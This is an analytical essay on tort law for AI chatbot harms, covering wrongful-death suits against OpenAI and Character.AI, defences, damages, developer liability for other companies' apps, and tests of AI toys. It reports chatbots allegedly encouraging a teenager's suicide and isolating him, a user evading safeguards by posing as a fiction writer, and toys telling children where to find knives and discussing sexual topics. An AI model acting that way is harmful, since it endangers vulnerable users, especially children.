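Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it ends the earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. They reasoned that the person who died had made a deliberate choice. There are several exceptions, and most chatbot suits over a death depend on one of them.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court set out two rules for when a defendant is liable for a person's suicide. The family in that case alleged that the defendants had harassed and humiliated a man until he killed himself. Under the first rule, a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. Under the second, a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable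 if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person kept some control.

The Raines' allegation that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on discussing suicide does not clearly meet the test for intentional harm. A company can knowingly take a risk to keep users engaged without wanting any of them to suffer. The family may have a stronger argument under the exception for an uncontrollable impulse, which would require psychiatric evidence about Adam's state of mind.

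Another exception is for custody, which Garcia could not show. The Florida cases that Conway cited base a hospital's duty on the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to "supervise, monitor[,] and restrain" the patient. A chatbot company can monitor everything a user types, but it cannot restrain the user.

California's supreme court refused to extend this duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), after a 24-year-old man they had counselled took his own life. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has even less responsibility for a user than a pastor has for a parishioner. That argument works best against a complaint that ChatGPT failed to get help. It is weaker if the family proves ChatGPT made the danger worse, because people ordinarily have a duty not to increase a risk even when they have no duty to rescue.

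Conway relied on that second idea in *Garcia* when she held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk and therefore had to reduce it or make sure that others took sufficient precautions. This largely avoids the traditional rule, since a company can create a general risk without taking charge of anybody. An appeals court might have wanted a narrower principle. Conway also decided only that a duty existed. Under *McCain*, the Florida decision she followed, duty concerns the general risk that an activity creates. Proximate cause concerns the specific injury, and a jury normally decides it.

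In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre points to the case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026). The case shows that words alone can count as a cause of death. But Carter knew her friend and what he was about to do, and a court would have to find that an AI company had comparable knowledge even though its employees may never have seen the conversation.

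### OpenAI's defences in *Raine*

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, which suggests that the family also expects the fuller record to help its case.

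One defence is that Adam was already at risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that he told the chatbot of "recurring suicidal thoughts" and other risk factors going back several years before he used it. If true, this bears on but-for cause, because a jury may find that he would have died anyway. The defence is incomplete, however, because under a long-standing rule a defendant must take an injured person as it finds him, so a vulnerable person can recover for harm that a sturdier one would have escaped. OpenAI also takes this history from what Adam told ChatGPT, and his disclosure gave the company reason to have its system treat his later messages as more dangerous.

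OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That is good evidence that the chatbot did not ignore his distress, and it may persuade jurors that one more referral would not have saved him. But the family argues that the chatbot also kept talking about suicide. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated Adam from the people close to him. If jurors find that it did, they may give the referrals little weight. The count also doesn't show whether a referral followed the most dangerous messages, or what else the reply contained.

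OpenAI also said that Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This shifts some of the blame to others, but it also weakens the defence based on referrals, because a teenager who reports that nobody listened needs more than repeated advice to talk to somebody.

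The third defence is misuse. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says Adam broke its terms by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safety measures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company also cites a term under which users agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

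Misuse usually defeats a product claim completely only if the maker could not have foreseen it. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use. The term about relying on output concerns the accuracy of answers, whereas the Raines complain of dependence and encouragement. *Greenman*, the lathe case, held that a manufacturer cannot use a contract to define its own responsibility for a defective product.

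The allegation that Adam got around the safeguards is a more serious problem for the family's case. If a teenager repeatedly disguised his purpose, for instance by claiming to be writing fiction, jurors may doubt that a reasonable safeguard would have worked. But a safeguard that a distressed 16-year-old can easily defeat may be inadequate. The outcome on this point will depend on whether Adam's real purpose was still apparent from the rest of the conversation.

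### Sharing the blame with teenagers and parents

Even if these arguments do not defeat the claim, they can reduce the damages. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility by percentage. If it values a family's loss at $10 million and puts 60 per cent of the blame on the teenager, the family could still recover $4 million in California but nothing in Texas or Florida, where a person who bears more than half of the fault recovers no damages. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, still bar a negligence claim if the injured person was at fault at all.

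The law judges a child's care against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. In California a child under five cannot be at fault. Pennsylvania presumes that children aged seven to 13 are incapable of negligence, but a defendant can try to prove otherwise. It presumes that those aged 14 and over are capable. Most of the teenagers in the chatbot suits were old enough for a jury to assign them some blame.

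It is less clear that a jury should blame a teenager for the suicide itself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's supreme court refused to let a hospital blame a patient for injuring herself when its duty was to prevent that. A family could make the same argument if a judge finds that OpenAI had a duty to respond to a disclosed suicide plan. The argument would be harder to make about steps a teenager took to bypass a filter while still thinking clearly.

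Parents' carelessness normally does not count as the child's own, so it should not bar a survival action, the claim the child could have brought. It can, however, reduce what the parents receive for their own loss in a wrongful-death claim. In California, a defendant may also ask the jury to assign a share of fault to a parent who is not being sued, which can reduce the damages for pain, suffering and loss of companionship.

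Whether a parent was careless depends on what that parent could have known. A parent who approved a homework assistant had little reason to read the conversations, but one who received a distress alert and ignored it would be in a weaker position. As developers add parental controls, they will probably argue more often that parents should have used them. That argument is weaker if many parents do not know the controls exist or if the alerts work badly.

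Defendants can also use family life to suggest another cause for a child's distress. In September 2026, teenagers and social-media companies disagreed about whether jurors in the next California trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may be relevant to the cause of a teenager's depression. It can also lead jurors to blame a family for reasons unrelated to the product, and the prospect of it may discourage some parents from suing.

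### Arbitration clauses and children

Many apps' terms require users to take disputes to arbitration, a private procedure without a jury. In September 2025 the mother of the autistic Texas boy told a Senate committee that Character Technologies had tried to send her case to arbitration based on terms her son accepted at 15. She said the company had also argued that those terms capped its liability at $100.

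In most states a minor can enter a contract but may cancel, or "disaffirm", it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. California's Family Code gives the same right to the heirs or representative of a minor who has died. An arbitration clause is part of the contract, so cancelling the contract normally removes it. Companies reply that a child cannot keep the benefits of an agreement and reject its burdens. In 2012 a federal court in Illinois accepted a version of this argument and held minors who had kept using Facebook to a clause about where they could sue. This argument is weak once a child has stopped using the app or has died.

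Parents who never accepted the terms have a further argument against arbitration, since a wrongful-death claim is for their own loss. California courts generally do not require relatives to arbitrate such a claim when only the deceased agreed to arbitration. A parent who opened the account or linked it to their own may have accepted an arbitration clause, so using parental controls could weaken a family's right to a jury trial.

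OpenAI's position on parental permission would also be hard to reconcile with an attempt to enforce such a clause. If Adam used ChatGPT without the permission its terms required, it is harder to call those terms a valid agreement with him.

### What research on chatbots and mental health can show

In scientific proof of causation, lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause a type of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed this plaintiff). Research on general causation is limited for chatbots and teenagers. In Psychiatric Times, the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expected experts to dispute causation case by case because there was no robust research on how chatbots affect psychological functioning at different ages.

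In the largest experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the random assignment doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who were already lonely may have used it more.

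Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Those who used generative AI every day had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The researchers measured use and mood at the same time, so they couldn't tell which came first.

Studies of young people are scarcer and do not all suggest harm. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for such advice, and 93 per cent of those found it helpful. These ratings are the users' own, and a reply can feel helpful while encouraging dependence. In a Chinese study, *AI Technology Panic*, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence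 on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

Simpson expects the companies to argue first that heavy chatbot use is a symptom of an illness, not its cause. The Chinese result supports that defence but does not settle the matter, because dependence on AI in general is different from months of conversation about suicide, and an average across thousands of adolescents can hide serious harm to a few. Coincidence is also a real possibility in any single case. In a 2023 federal survey, about a fifth of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. With most teenagers now using chatbots, many would have both used one and considered suicide even if the two were unrelated.

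Some courts use a simple calculation to get from a study to one person. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not, then the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure explains is roughly

(RR − 1) / RR

When exposure doubles the risk, it causes half of the cases among exposed people, so above a doubling it is more likely than not to have caused any given case. At a relative risk of 1.3, the share is about 23 per cent. Even if the whole association in the American adult survey were causal, it would not by itself prove that a chatbot caused one daily user's depression. Individual evidence could still prove it, because the average is a poor guide to the effect on an unusually vulnerable person or of an unusually harmful conversation.

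California does not require a perfect study before an expert may testify. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) relies on *Garner v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2024), about a railway worker who developed lymphoma after breathing diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study linked that cancer to diesel. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the first victims of a new hazard would otherwise lose before scientists had time to study it. Families suing over chatbots are in almost the same position as those first victims.

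An appeals court did, however, uphold the exclusion of an expert in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), which Kuhl also discusses. The expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on one trial, whose result he admitted might be due to chance, and disregarded studies that found no such link. An expert who relied only on the four-week chatbot experiment and ignored the Chinese study might also be excluded.

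Unlike most product cases, chatbot cases have a dated record of nearly everything the product and the user wrote to each other. A psychiatrist can see when suicidal thoughts first appeared, what the chatbot replied and whether the child's plans changed soon afterwards. For a single death, the transcript is likely to be more persuasive than any survey, although it omits the rest of the child's life and, like any record, cannot show directly what would have happened with a different reply.

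### The Los Angeles verdict

The social-media cases show how jurors handle this kind of proof. K.G.M.'s claim was the first of more than 1,600 coordinated claims to go to trial. She was 20 by the time of the verdict and said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying posts, and autoplay, which starts another video automatically. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, Meta's lawyer accepted that she had mental-health difficulties but denied that Instagram was a substantial factor in them.

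Kuhl had already admitted most of the testimony from the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation. One of them, Gary Goldfield, reviewed studies that pooled earlier research. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They include the association's strength and consistency, and whether the supposed cause came first. Kuhl excluded his opinion about what the companies knew or should have known. The companies objected that nobody could separate harm caused by features from harm caused by other people's posts. Kuhl replied that jurors often make such distinctions, for example when a wrongly dismissed employee was also going through a divorce.

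On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous to minors, that users would not realize this and that Meta had not warned them adequately. They found that Meta's negligence and its failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports that the jury assigned 70 per cent of the liability to Meta and 30 per cent to Google, which left no share for K.G.M. or her mother.

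In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", Insurance Journal (2026) reports. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents K.G.M., quotes a further finding that Meta showed "willful and conscious disregard" for its young users' safety. Both companies said they would appeal, and the verdict doesn't bind any other court.

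The trial concerned negligence, not strict liability. Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social-media platforms are not products for product liability purposes (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). A family suing OpenAI could therefore lose the argument that ChatGPT is a product and still win a negligence claim before a jury. In other respects, the comparison between social media and ChatGPT is mixed.

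| Issue | K.G.M.'s case | A chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the harmful words | Mostly other users | The developer's model |
| Design separate from content | Scrolling and autoplay work with any post | Possible for memory, hard for encouragement |
| Injury | Anxiety and depression | Often a suicide |
| Research | Many studies, including pooled analyses | Few studies, mostly surveys or adults |
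| Evidence about the individual | Her own and her mother's testimony | Transcripts, but sometimes no living user |

According to AEI, Kuhl's jurors could hold the companies liable only for harm from the design or operation of the platforms. A claim that a chatbot's memory, warmth and constant availability made a teenager dependent on it fits that instruction much better than a claim about one dangerous reply does. The family may not need to separate design from content to get around Section 230, but it may need to do so to answer a First Amendment defence.

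The difference in injury is just as important, because K.G.M.'s jurors did not have to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. Her verdict is therefore a closer parallel to the case of a teenager who survived and developed depression than to the Raines' case.

### The Meta settlement and the school districts

The states' case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and settled eight days later. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the settlement covers claims by 47 states. News reports give different totals because Meta settled several lawsuits at once. It agreed to pay up to $16.7 billion to resolve the suit at the centre of the trial and up to $18 billion overall, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

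Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, and about $5.3 billion of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safeguards and together paying the same amount. The full sum would average $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta must also limit children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, improve age assurance and let an independent auditor check the results. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

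The settlement is a better model for the states suing OpenAI than for families. It shows that states can obtain design changes as well as money, but no court decided whether Meta's platforms had caused any particular child's illness. According to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), Meta had argued that it could not have misled anyone about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognized psychiatric condition. OpenAI could argue something similar about dependence on chatbots, and the settlement does not resolve that argument. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

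School districts have had mixed results in suing the social-media companies. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. That February, a federal judge in California had let a rural Kentucky district's similar claims go to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

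A school district sues over its own costs, such as counselling for its pupils, so its losses are a step removed from the children's injuries. The November decision is therefore a warning to any district that hopes to recover such costs from OpenAI. It weakens the Raines' and the Habibs' cases much less, because each family is suing over the death of a child who used the product.

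## Whether the model developer is liable for another company's app

OpenAI is the obvious defendant in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, but many companion apps and toys use a model that another company trained. The company that offers the app or toy (the deployer) may be small or based abroad, so an injured child's family may also want to sue the model's developer. If a judge accepts that a chatbot is a product, the claim against the developer will probably depend on a rule that courts developed for parts such as pumps and truck seats.

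### The component-part rule

Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, the seller of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product if a defect in the part caused that harm. Even if the part is sound, the seller is liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration created a defect that caused the harm.

Tennessee's supreme court adopted the rule in a case about a factory that made microwave ovens. Each metal press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. The layout put a robot inside the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In 1996 McArthur Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. He sued Komatsu, which had made the presses. But another company had drawn the layout, and Davis's own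 expert criticized the line rather than the press.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, Drowota (2001) found that every court to consider the rule had adopted it. The Restatement's commentary calls it unjust and inefficient to make the seller of a sound part scrutinize a product it had no role in developing. Drowota also quoted a court that feared "stifled innovation" if suppliers had to hire experts to review their customers' plans.

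A seller substantially participates if, for example, it designs a part specially for the customer's product, helps modify the product to accept the part, or has a large role in choosing the part. Technical services or advice alone are not enough.

A Texas appeals court applied that limit in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*. Shannon Henry was hurt at an aluminium plant when a winding machine started fast although his co-worker had selected the slow speed. Toshiba had made the device that regulated the motor. The plant's owner, Alcoa, was responsible for the control panel that allegedly sent the device the wrong signal. Toshiba had also supplied a 46-page manual and a telephone help line. A jury awarded the Henrys $430,610, but the appeals court held that providing a generic manual for a device with many uses was not substantial participation. The court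 cited a similar case in which a small child drowned after her hair caught in a spa's intake. The pump's maker was not liable because the complaint concerned the plumbing and covers, which it had not designed.

Documentation that explains how to connect an app to a model is much like Toshiba's manual. A model developer faces a greater risk from the other part of the rule, because a model composes the words that a child reads rather than only carrying out a customer's instructions. If a model tends to produce text that encourages suicide, whatever app it is used in, a family can argue that the model itself is defective.

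The seller of a part does not have to add a safety feature that only one customer's use requires. People may disclose suicidal thoughts in almost any chat app, so a family can reasonably argue that the model itself should include a safeguard for those conversations. Refusing to explain how to light a match makes sense for a teddy bear but would be a nuisance in a camping app, so that safeguard is more naturally the toymaker's job. Many cases will be less clear, and Fischer (2002) observed that decisions about suppliers often appear "confused and contradictory".

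A missing warning can also make a part defective, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a California jury instruction. The seller generally need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a part is unsuitable for that buyer's special purpose. But a toymaker may know very little about language models, so it might need a warning that a model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

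### Google's position in *Garcia*

Garcia tried to use the component-part rule against Google. The founders of Character Technologies had developed a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. According to the complaint, Google refused their request to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Google nevertheless encouraged the two men to keep developing the technology. They began work on their startup while still employed there and left that November.

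In May 2023 Google agreed to provide the startup with cloud computing, including specialized chips, and received a convertible note, which is debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

The licence came months after Sewell Setzer's death, and the cloud partnership began only after he had started using the app. Garcia linked Google to the app most directly by alleging that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google".

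In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google denied making or distributing Character.AI and said that investing in the startup and providing services to it did not make Google responsible. Google also argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app. Judge Conway partly agreed, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a part if the startup had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and Conway allowed the claim to continue.

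Conway relied on Google's cloud services to find substantial participation. Garcia had alleged that without Google's chips, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". This is the weakest part of Conway's reasoning. A factory cannot run without electricity, but the power company does not help to design what the factory makes. Conway herself cited a case in which a company designed car seats jointly with a carmaker but did not substantially participate in integrating them. That company seems to have been more involved in design than one that supplies computing power. Garcia blamed the characters' human mannerisms for her son's death, so evidence that Google had helped to design them would have been much stronger.

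Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the startup's wrongdoing. She had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Carelessly failing to find out is not enough, nor is providing routine business services. Google denied both knowledge and assistance. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product. She also noted that Google's cloud services were tailored to the startup and available only to highly sophisticated customers.

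A company can know that one model has risks without knowing that another company's app, launched later, is defective. Because the case settled, no court examined evidence of what Google knew or how much it helped.

### Would developers stop offering their models?

Goldman objects that Conway's order seems to expose any developer whose model goes into another company's product to strict liability for the resulting harm. Developers might then keep their models for their own apps. Other companies could no longer adapt those models for their own audiences, and the few large developers would become even more dominant. The concern is reasonable, because it would be expensive for a developer with thousands of customers to investigate what each one is building, and the developer would have to charge all of them for the risk.

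The substantial-participation requirement, properly applied, resolves much of this objection. Google allegedly had a long and close relationship with Character Technologies, and few customers would have such a relationship with a developer. A programmer who signs up with a credit card and reads the documentation is more like Alcoa with its manual.

Conway's reliance on cloud services could still cause the problem Goldman fears. When an app calls a model over an application programming interface, the model usually runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer's computing power is then as necessary to the app as Google's allegedly was to Character.AI. If supplying necessary computing power were enough, nearly every developer that sells access to a model would count as participating in the design of its customers' apps. A court could avoid this result by requiring the developer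 to have helped with the design decision that caused the harm.

The requirement does not protect a developer whose model is itself defective. But that developer would face similar liability if it put the model in its own app, so refusing to supply other companies would reduce its legal risk but not remove it.

### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways in which a model can reach a child.

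| Arrangement | Who can see the child's age | Who can change the behaviour | Who can pay | Developer's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Developer | Developer | Developer | Responsible for the whole product |
| Companion app that calls a model | Mainly the deployer | Both companies | Developer, and perhaps the deployer | Liable for a defective model or for substantial help with the app's design |
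| Toy with a model inside | Toymaker knows the age group | Both companies | Often the developer or a large retailer | As for the companion app, with more risk of negligence if it knew about the toy |
| Downloadable model that someone has altered | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Perhaps nobody | Usually not liable for harm caused by the alteration |

The component-part rule is unnecessary when a developer runs its own chatbot. OpenAI holds ChatGPT users' account records, can change the model and has the money to pay damages.

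The deployer of a companion app normally has the user's stated birth date and payment details. It also writes the instructions that give a character its personality and decides what the character remembers. The developer may receive only the messages, although these can reveal a child's age. The developer can still retrain the model, filter its replies or cut off the deployer. Most leading AI companies monitor the requests they receive, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Monitoring could support a negligence claim if the developer had learned from it that many of the app's users were distressed children, even though monitoring is not participation in the app's design.

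Closer cooperation would change the developer's position. In June 2025 the toy company Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI. If OpenAI's engineers helped design a character for a Mattel product and the design harmed a child, OpenAI could hardly compare itself to a company that had only supplied a manual.

### The Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published that November by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports tests of several AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the researchers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The tests showed what the bear could tell a child, but they did not involve an injury.

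OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualize minors, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy also withdrew the bear, but Malay Mail (2025) reported that it was back on sale about two weeks after the report. Futurism noticed that the bear's web portal offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG's possible explanations include that FoloToy made a false claim or that it used a downloadable OpenAI model, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Landymore adds that the company could have opened an account under another name.

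If a child were hurt after following instructions from FoloToy's GPT-4o teddy bear, the family would have a stronger design claim against FoloToy than against OpenAI. FoloToy knew it was making a toy, so it didn't need an age check to know that children would use it. GPT-4o's explanation of how to light a match would be unremarkable in an app for adults. Some adults also want detailed sexual conversation, although the family could argue that the model should have refused it once it was playing a child's teddy bear.

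The negligence claim against OpenAI would depend on what the company knew about the toy and how easily it could have found out. When PIRG signed up for developer access in early 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reports. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. A developer could easily ask whether a product is for children and use the answers to decide which products to test. A toymaker could lie, but the lie would help the developer's defence.

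A developer may also be unable to tell whether a toy uses its model. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG found claims that more than 20 toys used OpenAI's systems, but some of the claims misspelled the product names. A family would have to establish which model produced the harmful reply before using the component-part rule against anyone.

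Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that FoloToy's Kumma had improved by PIRG's November 2026 tests, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Alilo's bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. A $120 toy panda gave a 10-point list of places to find knives. Kumma's improvement suggests that a safer toy was feasible, though the tests don't establish whether FoloToy or a model developer caused the improvement.

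Many toymakers may be unable to pay a large judgment. In March 2026, Senator Gillibrand and other senators wrote that an Amazon search for "AI toys" produced more than 2,000 results, with prices starting below $10 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Strict liability also covers retailers, so a family might sue the shop. Courts disagree about whether an online marketplace counts as the seller of goods that other companies list there.

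### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and train it further. The developer then cannot see the users or their messages, or recall the copies. If FoloToy did switch to a downloadable model, OpenAI's suspension of its account would not have affected the bear.

Under section 402A of the Second Restatement, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change from the condition in which the seller supplied it. Suppose a programmer retrains a published model so that it no longer refuses sexual requests, and a 14-year-old then uses it through a companion app. The original developer could argue that the programmer created the defect. That argument would fail if the original model already tended to encourage self-harm and the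 programmer had changed only its tone.

Experts could test both the original model and the altered version. If the original refused the child's messages and the altered version did not, the alteration was probably responsible. The family could respond that developers know people remove safeguards. Some states hold makers liable for alterations they should have foreseen, but the family would still have to show that the developer could have made the safeguards harder to remove, or that publishing the weights was unreasonable. The person who altered the model would be the more obvious defendant, but may be anonymous or have no money.

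### Contracts between developers and deployers

Developers use contracts to make deployers responsible for children's safety. Google forbids customers from using its models in services directed at under-18s or likely to attract them. OpenAI allows some toymakers to use its models but says they must keep minors safe. Anthropic requires its customers to use age-appropriate safeguards. NBC News Clone reports that Anthropic's additional guidelines on products for minors never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals rather than organizations. xAI's consumer terms exclude children under 13, but its business terms don't contain the same language.

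A usage policy can help the developer show that it did not help design a children's product and had told the deployer not to make one. But like an age limit, the policy can also show that the developer foresaw the use it prohibited. A developer that enforces its policy has a better defence than one that waits for a consumer group to find violations. PIRG found at least five toys described as using Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban on such use. If those descriptions are accurate, the ban alone did little to keep the model away from children.

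An indemnity clause is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from certain claims. Suppose a toymaker has promised to indemnify a model developer, and a family wins $5 million from the developer. The developer must pay the family and can then demand the money from the toymaker. If the toymaker has only $300,000, the developer bears at least $4.7 million of the loss. A large toy company may instead have enough bargaining power to make the developer cover claims caused by the model.

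Neither kind of clause binds the child, who did not agree to it. A three-year-old who talks to a toy bear has not accepted the model developer's terms, and a parent who set up the toy may have accepted only the toymaker's. A cap on damages in the contract between the two companies therefore does not limit what the child can recover from either.

A jury may also divide fault among the companies, as in Aubin's asbestos case, and its division may differ from the one in their contract. If a jury assigned 30 per cent of the fault to a model developer and 70 per cent to a toymaker, an indemnity clause could still require the toymaker to reimburse the developer's share. Developers can make this promise more reliable by requiring deployers to carry liability insurance, which would also give an injured child a better chance of collecting from the toymaker.

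## How liability rules affect spending on safety

Damages compensate a family after a child gets hurt, but liability is also supposed to make preventing an injury cheaper for the developer than paying for it. In the standard economic model, negligence and strict liability lead a company to buy the same safeguards. In practice, many injured people never recover any damages, which weakens the incentive to prevent injuries under both rules. Companies can also respond to the threat of lawsuits in ways that make nobody safer.

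### The Hand formula

The formula for negligence, B < P × L, comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew moving barges nearby adjusted its lines. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left 21 hours earlier.

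Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He thought this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the damage it would then do (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The probability was higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. The burden included restricting the attendant's freedom, since he had to go ashore sometimes. Hand held that somebody should have been aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

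The probability of harm also varies between a chatbot's users. A developer doesn't have to treat every user as being in crisis, but a message about suicide raises P, as a storm warning does for a barge. The formula works best when a court applies it to one precaution at a time. Suppose a developer already has one team reviewing alerts, and a second team would cost $5 million a year and prevent one $10 million injury every four years. The second team's expected benefit is $2.5 million a year, which is less than its cost, so not adding it isn't negligent, regardless of how many injuries the first team prevents.

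### Levels of care and levels of activity

Hand's formula tells a court when a company was careless. The economist Steven Shavell asked how a company behaves when it knows which rule the court will apply. The model in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with a company that spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more, and an accident causes harm h. The total cost to society is therefore

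x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x\*, minimizes the total cost of care and harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for both, so it minimizes its own cost by choosing x\*. Under negligence, suppose the court requires care of exactly x\*. A company that meets this standard pays only x\*. If it spent less, it would also have to pay damages and its total cost would be higher, so it again chooses x\*.

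The rules differ in their effect on activity, meaning how much of the risky thing the company does. Let z be the number of times it does it and b(z) the benefit it gets. Society does best when

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

is as large as possible. Under strict liability, each extra unit of activity costs the company x\* + p(x\*)h, which is its full cost to society. Under negligence, a careful company pays only x\*, so it does too much. A careful driver still occasionally hits a pedestrian, but a driver who never has to pay for those accidents has less reason to leave the car at home.

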